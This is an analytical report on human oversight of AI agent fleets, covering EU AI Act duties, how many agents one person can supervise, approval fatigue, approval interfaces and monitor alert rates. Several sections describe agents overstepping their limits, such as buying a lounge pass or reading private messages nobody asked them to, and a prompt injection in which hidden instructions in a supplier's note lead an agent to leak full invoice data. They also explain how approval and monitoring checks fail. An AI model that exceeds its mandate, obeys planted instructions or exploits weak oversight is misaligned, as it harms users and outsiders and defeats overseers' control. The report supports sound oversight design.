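The directive also bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining overseers for doing their job, including when they override the system. Article 26 of the AI Act offers no such protection. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires a competent human in the loop but that nobody says who this person is or how exactly to comply. Article 26 partly answers this by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. But an overseer who is afraid of slowing the work down has no real authority, and the AI Act contains no specific safeguard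 against that.

### How many agents per person?

None of the three laws limits how many agents one person may oversee. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The supermarket chain could rely on this to defend its ratio of forty agents to one person.

An inspector could reasonably reply that someone who can't keep up is not in a position to "duly monitor" the system, as Article 14 requires, and lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The requirement that oversight match the context of use supports the same conclusion. These arguments could show that a particular ratio is too high, but the chain still wouldn't know in advance which ratio is acceptable.

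The provider could limit the number of agents per overseer in the instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so if the limit were ten, a deployer that assigned an overseer an eleventh agent would be in breach. This is probably the simplest way to get a binding limit under the present law, but a provider that sets a low limit makes its product more expensive to run than a competitor's.

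Member states could also act through national law. According to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI. A limit on the supervisor's workload might qualify, since she is a worker too. A limit meant only to protect applicants would be harder to justify on that basis.

The EDPS checklist comes closer to setting a workload limit than the legislation does. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for operators who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Operators should also be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But the EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance, and each institution sets its own maximum workload.

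### What makes oversight "effective"

The disagreement over numbers reflects a deeper one about the word "effective" in Article 14(1).

On the narrowest reading, the duty is only about the product: the provider has to design the system so that someone can oversee it, and supply the right tools and information. This reading fits the wording best, because paragraph 4 is about what overseers are "enabled" to do. It also suits a duty that the provider has to meet before any customer uses the system. But a well-designed dashboard would then satisfy the duty even if every customer gave each supervisor far too many agents.

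The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) judges oversight by its results instead. It calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Oversight is meaningful if a person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. The paper lists assumptions that mislead organisations, such as that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, or that no automated decision-making takes place if a human is supervising. The EDPS offers no legal interpretation, but its approach matches the aim in Article 14(2). A test based on results is difficult for providers because they cannot know in advance what results their customers' overseers will achieve.

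The two readings conflict over the supermarket chain. Suppose its supervisor has excellent tools but catches almost none of the fleet's wrongful rejections. On the narrow reading, the provider has done its job and any fault lies with the chain. On the reading that results count, the oversight was not effective and the provider may be at fault too. No court has had to choose between them, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

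A middle position seems the most defensible. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and Article 14(3) ties the oversight measures to the context of use. A provider that markets a fleet for one supervisor should therefore have to show that one competent person can oversee it at the advertised size. The provider would not be responsible for a customer who ignored the instructions and doubled the number of agents.

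Regulators would still need a way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists are easy to apply but may fall short of the Act's goal of reducing risk. Checklists can also keep growing, with items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and it is unclear how often to repeat the assessment.

For now, organisations have mostly drafts and interim guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14 for use until European standards are ready. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC consulted on their *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) until February 2026. The most important document for compliance is the draft European standard prEN 18229-3, which Germany's standards body, DIN, published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026),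 with comments open until 7 October. If the Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The DIN contents list groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these involves approving each action in advance. Only the part on biometric identification covers preventing the use of unreviewed results, which mirrors the structure of Article 14. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, overload, and testing for automation bias.

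Another clause in the draft standard covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Article 14 has no explicit exception for systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. If the final standard accepts limits and later review in such cases, large fleets will have a way to comply that the Act does not spell out.

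## Calculating how many agents one person can oversee

EU law sets no maximum number of agents per overseer, so each organisation has to calculate its own. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the common claim that one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet that runs continuously. Whether that is true of a particular fleet depends on a few numbers, most of which its operator can estimate.

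### Forty agents and 1,200 actions an hour

An agent in the accounts office takes twelve actions to process each invoice, most of which only involve reading or comparing documents. Suppose three are consequential, meaning that they change something outside the agent: entering the invoice in the ledger, scheduling the payment and emailing the supplier a payment date. If each agent processes ten invoices an hour, it takes 30 consequential actions an hour, and the fleet of forty takes 1,200.

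If each review takes one minute, every hour of the fleet's work requires 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of reviewing. The company would need 20 people reviewing without a break, one for every two agents. If it sends only 2% of the actions to a person, there are 24 reviews an hour, which the manager can do alone in 24 minutes.

The general formula is:

review minutes per hour = agents × consequential actions per agent per hour × share sent to a person × minutes per review

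*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. The last column of this table therefore assumes that each person reviews for at most 70% of each hour, and rounds the number of people up to a whole number.

| Share of the 1,200 actions sent to a person | Minutes per review | Review minutes per hour | People needed at 70% busy |
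|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,200 | 29 |
| 10% | 1 | 120 | 3 |
| 5% | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| 2% | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 2% | 3 | 72 | 2 |
| 2% | 5 | 120 | 3 |

One minute is optimistic for the reviews that matter most. Phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details could easily take five minutes, and then even 2% is too much for one person.

The 2% is also an assumption, and choosing which actions to send for review is a separate problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At those rates, the accounts office would need about eight reviewers for the first system or six for the second, even if they never paused. The two systems were not paying invoices, so the exact figures may not carry over, and 76% would be far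 too low a target for payments.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers met the same problem when they wanted one person to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots a person can effectively operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and on interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes:

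fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can run unattended for ten minutes and each intervention takes the manager two minutes. While one agent runs, she can attend to five others, so she can oversee six in total (10 ÷ 2 + 1). Each agent takes up two minutes in every twelve, or one sixth of her attention.

The formula gives the same answers as the head count. If the manager has to approve every action, each agent acts once every two minutes and spends one of those minutes waiting for her. Neglect time and interaction time are both one minute, so fan-out is two, and 40 agents need 20 people. If she has to approve only 2% of actions, each agent needs her for one minute in every hundred, so fan-out is 100. Overseeing 100 agents would keep her busy the whole time, so the 70% limit reduces the number to 70.

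The "plus one" is the agent she is dealing with. If that agent stops work while it waits for her approval, she is overseeing six agents but only five are working.

Neglect time is the harder number to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first gave simulated robots random goals and timed how long they made progress alone. This method overestimated neglect time, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. They switched to timing how long robots ran between commands in actual use. A vendor's demonstration that an agent can run alone for an hour probably overstates its neglect time for the same reason.

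Benchmarks don't measure how many agents one person can oversee. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that this differs from how long an agent can safely be left unattended.

### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, but in practice requests overlap and agents have to queue. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly one minute, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 20 seconds when the manager is busy 40% of the time, as she is with 24 requests an hour. The wait rises to 70 seconds when she is busy 70% of the time, and to four and a half minutes at 90%. If the fleet is large enough to keep her fully occupied, the queue keeps growing.

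Agents lose less time waiting for a person when they have other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. An agent with a pending question can continue any work that does not depend on the answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer in existing records.

Switching between tasks also takes time. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows, which would increase interaction time. If it rises from two minutes to three in the earlier example, fan-out falls from six to four.

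Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula. They counted the time an agent spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If agents wait three minutes on average, the manager can oversee three instead of six. This number is meant as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many agents someone could actually handle.

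These calculations all use averages, but failures often happen together. If the bank changes its payment website one morning, all forty agents may ask for help within the same minute. If the manager spends a minute on each request, the last agent waits 39 minutes, even though the manager's average workload for the day has barely changed.

An overloaded manager may never build up a visible queue, because she can always review faster by reading less. One person can approve 1,200 actions an hour at three seconds each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any failure gets through. A log showing that someone approved every action is therefore poor evidence that the ratio of agents to people is acceptable.

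### Drone and robot experiments

Most of the experiments on these formulas are about twenty years old and used simulations. In 2004, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in mazes, with 18 simulated robots available to each person. With robots that simply stopped at obstacles, people kept an average of 1.46 robots going at once. With robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.11 going, and 9.09 in an easier maze. The people and the controls were similar, so most of the difference came from the robots and the task.

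Tripling the speed of the simplest robots also cut fan-out, from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people could not keep even one robot going all the time. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, cut fan-out for the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97.

By 2008, simulation studies had found that one operator could control from one to twelve aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft did by themselves. Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission, using one of four versions of the planning software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which is a clear case of a human on the loop. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36% in that version and by up to 67% in the others.

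Between 63% and 72% of the waiting happened because operators had not realised that a drone needed them. One version recommended schedule changes to even out the workload, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result still suggests that a helpful dashboard may not solve the problem.

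A much larger number comes from a US military research programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. At an army training site in November 2021, one trained commander at a time directed a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots through a virtual-reality headset. Software that estimated the commanders' workload classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 readings.

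The commanders chose tactics, such as surveying a building, rather than overseeing 100 robots one at a time. Software could pick the robots to carry out each tactic. Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting a play, in an announcement from Oregon State University. The equivalent in the accounts office would be telling the fleet to pay all matched invoices from known suppliers this week. A person can give that kind of instruction to forty agents or four hundred, but the swarm study measured workload and completed missions, not whether the commander would have caught one robot's mistake.

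### People running software agents

Most people who use software agents still run one at a time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed a week's use of OpenAI's agent Codex in June 2026. About 67% of users on company accounts and 64% of those on personal accounts never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI's own employees, only 11% ran one at a time, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

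The 1% of OpenAI's employees who used agents the most each ran at least 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about nine agents running throughout an eight-hour shift. Those employees have no usage limits and know the product unusually well, so their habits may show where other workplaces are heading. But the researchers counted any overlap of more than 30 seconds, which measures how many agents people start but not how closely they check them.

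*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at supervision, through interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding agents. Most ran two to four at once, and three was the most common number. One developer described handing small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud, but the most that any of the others reported ever running at once was eight. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. They missed requests for help, sometimes discovering much later that an agent had been stuck on a question, and one developer forgot what they had asked another agent to do.

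The team then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and tested it on 16 developers, who each worked with and without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and people completed 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tasks lasted only 20 minutes, and nobody had to review the code, which is the part of oversight that takes longest.

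Reading speed alone explains why people skim, because an average adult can't read as fast as even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five.

These numbers are far below forty, but they aren't fully comparable, because developers give each agent a different, open-ended task and have to remember all of them, while invoice agents repeat the same one. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once. Adomaitis calls terminals a remarkably poor interface for running several agents, since they don't show how one agent's work affects another's. Better tools and more uniform work should raise the number of agents one person can oversee, though none of these studies tested anything close to forty.

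### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, operates at about that ratio. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), around 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 for every hour an assistant worked.

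The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a question when its software has low confidence about a situation, and it can use or reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Most assistants are therefore neither in the loop nor on the loop, as the European guidelines use those terms. They respond only to requests, and a car does not send one when its software makes a mistake with high confidence.

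So 43 to one is evidence that a company can staff a helpline at that level, but it should not serve as a precedent for one person monitoring 43 agents. To calculate fan-out, an inspector would also need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often interventions occur.

Average request rates hide spikes in demand, and Waymo's system had already failed during one. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests, a backlog, and delays that added to the congestion.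 An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. Fan-out doesn't account for this because it treats every robot as independent.

### Hiring, slowing down or running fewer agents

The arithmetic shows that one person can give only a limited number of approvals. A company may still be able to approve every action, because it decides how many people it employs, how many agents it runs and how fast the agents work.

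At the 70% limit, one person can give 42 one-minute approvals an hour. To have every consequential action approved, the accounts office could hire 29 reviewers. It could instead keep one manager and either run a single agent or limit each of the forty agents to about one consequential action an hour. Those two options would defeat the purpose of having a fleet, but hiring might not. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to process an invoice by hand, the fleet's 400 invoices an hour would take 100 clerks, so a company that employed 29 people to approve everything would still need less than a third of the staff. When a company says individual approval is impossible, it may only mean that approval would cost more than planned. Lawmakers should ask which it is before they accept the argument.

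Slowing agents down has drawbacks too. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a slower robot can be left alone for longer but takes longer to reach its target. In trials described in *Relic* (2026), other agents kept working while a person considered whether to approve something. Pausing them all gave the person control, but the whole organisation then ran at the speed of human decisions. That may be acceptable for invoices due in thirty days, but a taxi at a junction can't wait as long, although Waymo did eventually suspend its service during the power cut and tell its cars to pull over.

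Waymo's longer-term response was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could handle dark signals more decisively. If the cars need less help as a result, their neglect time rises and the company can safely run more of them per assistant. But a company can also improve its ratio by having its agents ask for help less often, even if they are no more reliable. In the accounts office, sending the manager 1% of actions instead of 2% would in theory double the number of agents she could oversee. The harm would appear only when one of the actions she no longer saw turned out to be wrong.

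## Choosing which actions a person must approve

An accounts manager who can give about 42 one-minute approvals an hour cannot review all 1,200 consequential actions her forty agents take, so someone has to choose which ones wait for her approval. Vendors now mostly make that choice through default settings, which users change as they work.

### How approval works in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, used to ask by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It could read and search files without asking, because doing so changes nothing. Whether it asked therefore depended on the kind of tool it was using, regardless of the likely harm. A user got the same sort of request whether the agent was about to delete a temporary file or a customer database.

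The user typically sees the command rather than its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is inside. The equivalent in the accounts office would be a request to "update supplier records" with no list of the bank accounts it would change. Of the 290 user reports the paper analysed, 31 involved uninformative requests like these, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

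Clicking "always allow" creates a standing rule, and the agent stops asking about any action that matches it. The rule may cover far more than the action the user was looking at. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any command that runs a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned approvals off.

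In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks actions and blocks the risky ones. A person has to approve actions again only after the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

### Four criteria and six actions

A better trigger for approval would be what an action does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts actions into plain categories such as spending money, sending information and deleting something. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about risk and whether they could undo an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists more than twenty rules for blocking actions, including those that irreversibly destroy data or affect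 other people's work. Zhu and Cai add that outsiders can suffer the consequences of an agent's actions without having delegated anything to it.

These sources suggest four criteria:

- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action, and would notice in time to do so.
- **Size of harm:** how much the company or anyone else could lose.
- **Effect on outsiders:** whether the loss could fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
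- **Novelty:** whether the fleet has a record of handling similar cases well.

One way to combine them is to require approval when an action could do serious harm and either nobody could undo it in time or the case is new. A smaller harm should count as serious if outsiders would bear it. The table applies this rule to six actions in the accounts office.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Outsiders affected? | New or unusual? | Approval? |
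|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a matched invoice in the ledger | Yes | Small | No | No | No |
| Schedule a €400 payment to a regular supplier | Until four o'clock | Small | Slightly | No | No |
| Email a supplier a payment date | No | Small | Slightly | No | No |
| Pay €5,000 to a new supplier | Rarely, once paid | Serious | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Change bank details before an €18,000 payment | Only until the payment | Serious | Yes, the supplier | Yes | Yes |
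| Send the external auditor a file of invoice data | No | Serious | Yes, suppliers | Sometimes | Yes |

Irreversibility alone would be a poor trigger for requiring approval. Nobody can unsend an email, but the fleet sends 400 routine ones an hour, too many for a person to review. A change to bank details is easy to reverse in the database, but the payment that follows is not, so the manager has to judge the two together.

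The first three rows are the routine work that makes up the 1,200 actions, so the manager would approve none of them individually. The finance director's rule already covers changes of bank details. The criteria would also require approval for first payments to new suppliers and for files that leave the company. If each of these took five minutes to check, she could handle about eight an hour.

Software should detect these cases from recorded facts, such as an account number that differs from the one on file, a supplier with no earlier payments, or an attachment on a message to an outside address. If the agent decides which cases are unusual, it will not ask for approval when it has misunderstood a case.

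### How often people approve

Anthropic's August 2026 article reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests, and an earlier article reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

Experienced users also require approval less often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users in a February 2026 Anthropic study let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to be moving from approving actions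 to monitoring them, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Programmers can also be more relaxed about approvals than an accounts office. They usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo many of an agent's mistakes, while a company may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

### Four ways approval fails

Suppose the manager has approved 150 harmless requests by three o'clock. An agent then asks to change a supplier's bank details in response to an email from a fraudster.

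By now she expects every request to be fine, so she reads less of each one. This is called approval fatigue. She may miss the dangerous request because it looks much like the 150 before it.

Even if she reads this one, automation bias makes her more likely to accept the change because the system proposed it. She would need a specific reason to reject it, and the screen doesn't show one.

Anchoring makes this worse. The manager sees the agent's conclusion before forming her own, so she starts by assuming the new account is valid. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often when they saw its decision first.

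Finally, she may be judging the action by the agent's own account of it. If the request includes the words "supplier confirmed by email", she is relying on the agent to have checked who sent the email. Anthropic designed its classifier to avoid this problem by giving it the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. A human approver who has only the agent's explanation is less able to judge the action than the classifier is.

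### Three experiments with agents

Anthropic measured the combined effect of these failures by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

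Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so the 13.6% rate may not hold for an accounts manager. The decline over a session is more informative and is consistent with approval fatigue. But even the early rate was very low, so sending people fewer requests would not be enough.

The information in the approval request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, but an ordinary approval request doesn't show the earlier step in which the agent copied the full data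 into the report.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
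| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Better requests also took about twice as long to review, which roughly halves the number one person can handle. Because half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a manager who sees one fraud a year.

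Yan tested whether people supervise an agent better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model approved the safer actions and referred the other ten to the person, people blocked 53.9%, so cutting requests almost in half did not help in such a short session.

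A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of this group joined later and were not randomly assigned, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. An organisation that wants a firm limit should therefore set the "never" rules itself.

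### Professionals overseeing AI recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger experiment on AI advice, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan.

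The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used those results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" AI did not. About a third of the professionals received advice from each kind, and the rest received none. The professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

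The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Not following the recommendations cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the borrowers it recommended repaid 120.

Even the AI's weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. They somewhat favoured women without AI, but with the generic AI they favoured men and chose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap, but German professionals remained biased against Italian applicants.

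The conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better. A difference in tasks probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code. The professionals had to choose someone whether or not they followed the advice, while a user who rejects an agent's request holds up their own work. Neither study tested this explanation.

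Asking overseers how they work would not have revealed the problem. Professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it than those who didn't. Yan's three groups reported similar levels of control, although one let through many more excessive actions.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. If the supermarket chain from earlier had a recruiter approve each rejection, that would not show that its hiring is fair. The chain would have to check the final decisions for bias, including those where the recruiter overrode the agents.

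### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. But the operator must still handle the rare, difficult cases, which need the most skill.

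An accounts manager who spent years matching invoices by hand might notice that a supplier's email sounds wrong. After two years of clicking "approve", she may be less likely to notice, and her successor may never learn how.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents will learn to produce more such summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

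Some of their evidence for lapses in attention comes from work with agents. They repeatedly cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversee coding agents, and they add developers' complaints about the work. Anthropic's trial also supports them on this point.

The evidence for lost skill is more indirect. It comes mainly from research on older automation and other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising forty agents. The paper describes no study that tested overseers before and after months of supervising agents, so its central claim is a reasonable prediction that still needs a direct test.

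Their remedies fall into several groups:

- **Friction:** overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** software checks whatever needs no judgment, and overseers review related actions together.
- **Practice:** overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Working conditions:** organisations schedule breaks and rotate staff, and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve.
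- **Separation of roles:** the person who approves an action does not benefit from it.
- **Checks on the overseer:** organisations track review times and plant known errors, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

Several of these remedies make each review slower, and users may dislike them.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors.

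Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that better tools would solve only part of the problem. Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but reviewers with the best interface still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Tired managers would also still need breaks, whatever interface they used.

### Where approval works

Approval works best when decisions are few, mistakes would be serious and the approver can see what will happen. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, because a plan sets out a whole piece of work while it is still easy to change. Some of those rejections will have been about preference rather than safety, but they show that people read plans and object to some of them.

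People also distinguish between actions when the consequences are obvious. In Yan's experiment, 88% of those who reviewed every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Some users already choose which actions to check themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the classifier for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews code on his behalf in a way that affects other teams, he checks each review himself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

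Automated checks can handle much of the rest. Hossain and colleagues tested software that traced where data had come from and blocked anything that broke the user's instructions or could not be verified. With one agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. They suggest sending the cases the software can't verify to a person, with a note of what is missing.

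For a change of bank details, the approval screen should show the old and new account numbers, the address the request came from and the payments waiting to go out. All of this should come from the company's records rather than the agent's summary. The system should not let the manager approve the change until she has recorded the result of her call to the supplier.

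## Monitoring running agents and stopping them

Even if the accounts manager approves every change of bank details and every first payment to a new supplier, nearly all of the fleet's 1,200 consequential actions an hour go ahead without her approval. She is on the loop for those actions, and she can prevent harm only if four things happen in order. The system has to record what each agent did. A rule, another AI or the manager herself has to flag the few actions that look wrong. Someone has to understand the flag well enough to decide what to do. Finally, the intervention has to come in time to change the outcome.

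This chain is less reliable than any single step in it. If each of the four steps works nine times out of ten, and failures are independent, the chain works about two times out of three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Developers also put unequal effort into the steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh found that the agent systems they observed mostly emphasise intervention. A confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

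Records can be too long to be useful. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Checking their answer, two city names, would take about half an hour of reading. A manager can't read forty logs of that length, and so depends on whatever flags the unusual cases.

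### Sixty-five alerts an hour

Suppose 0.5% of the fleet's 1,200 hourly actions are harmful, which is six an hour. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- real alerts: 6 × 0.90 = 5.4 an hour
- false alerts: 1,194 × 0.05 = 59.7 an hour

The manager gets about 65 alerts an hour, and one in twelve flags a harmful action. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to one, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. At one minute per alert, she would need about 65 minutes to review each hour's alerts, so she couldn't keep up.

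The first row of this table is that case. The others change one or two of the assumptions.

| Harmful share of actions | Monitor catches | Monitor wrongly flags | Alerts an hour | Real alerts | Harmful actions missed in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 65 | 1 in 12 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 17 | 1 in 3 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.5% | 10 | 3 in 8 | 19 |
| 0.05% | 90% | 5% | 61 | 1 in 112 | 0.5 |

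The second row shows how much a company gains by reducing false alarms. The third shows the effect of doing this the tempting way, by making the monitor less sensitive. The manager would welcome ten alerts instead of 65, but the monitor would miss 19 harmful actions a day instead of five. She would not notice these misses unless someone checked a random sample of unflagged actions.

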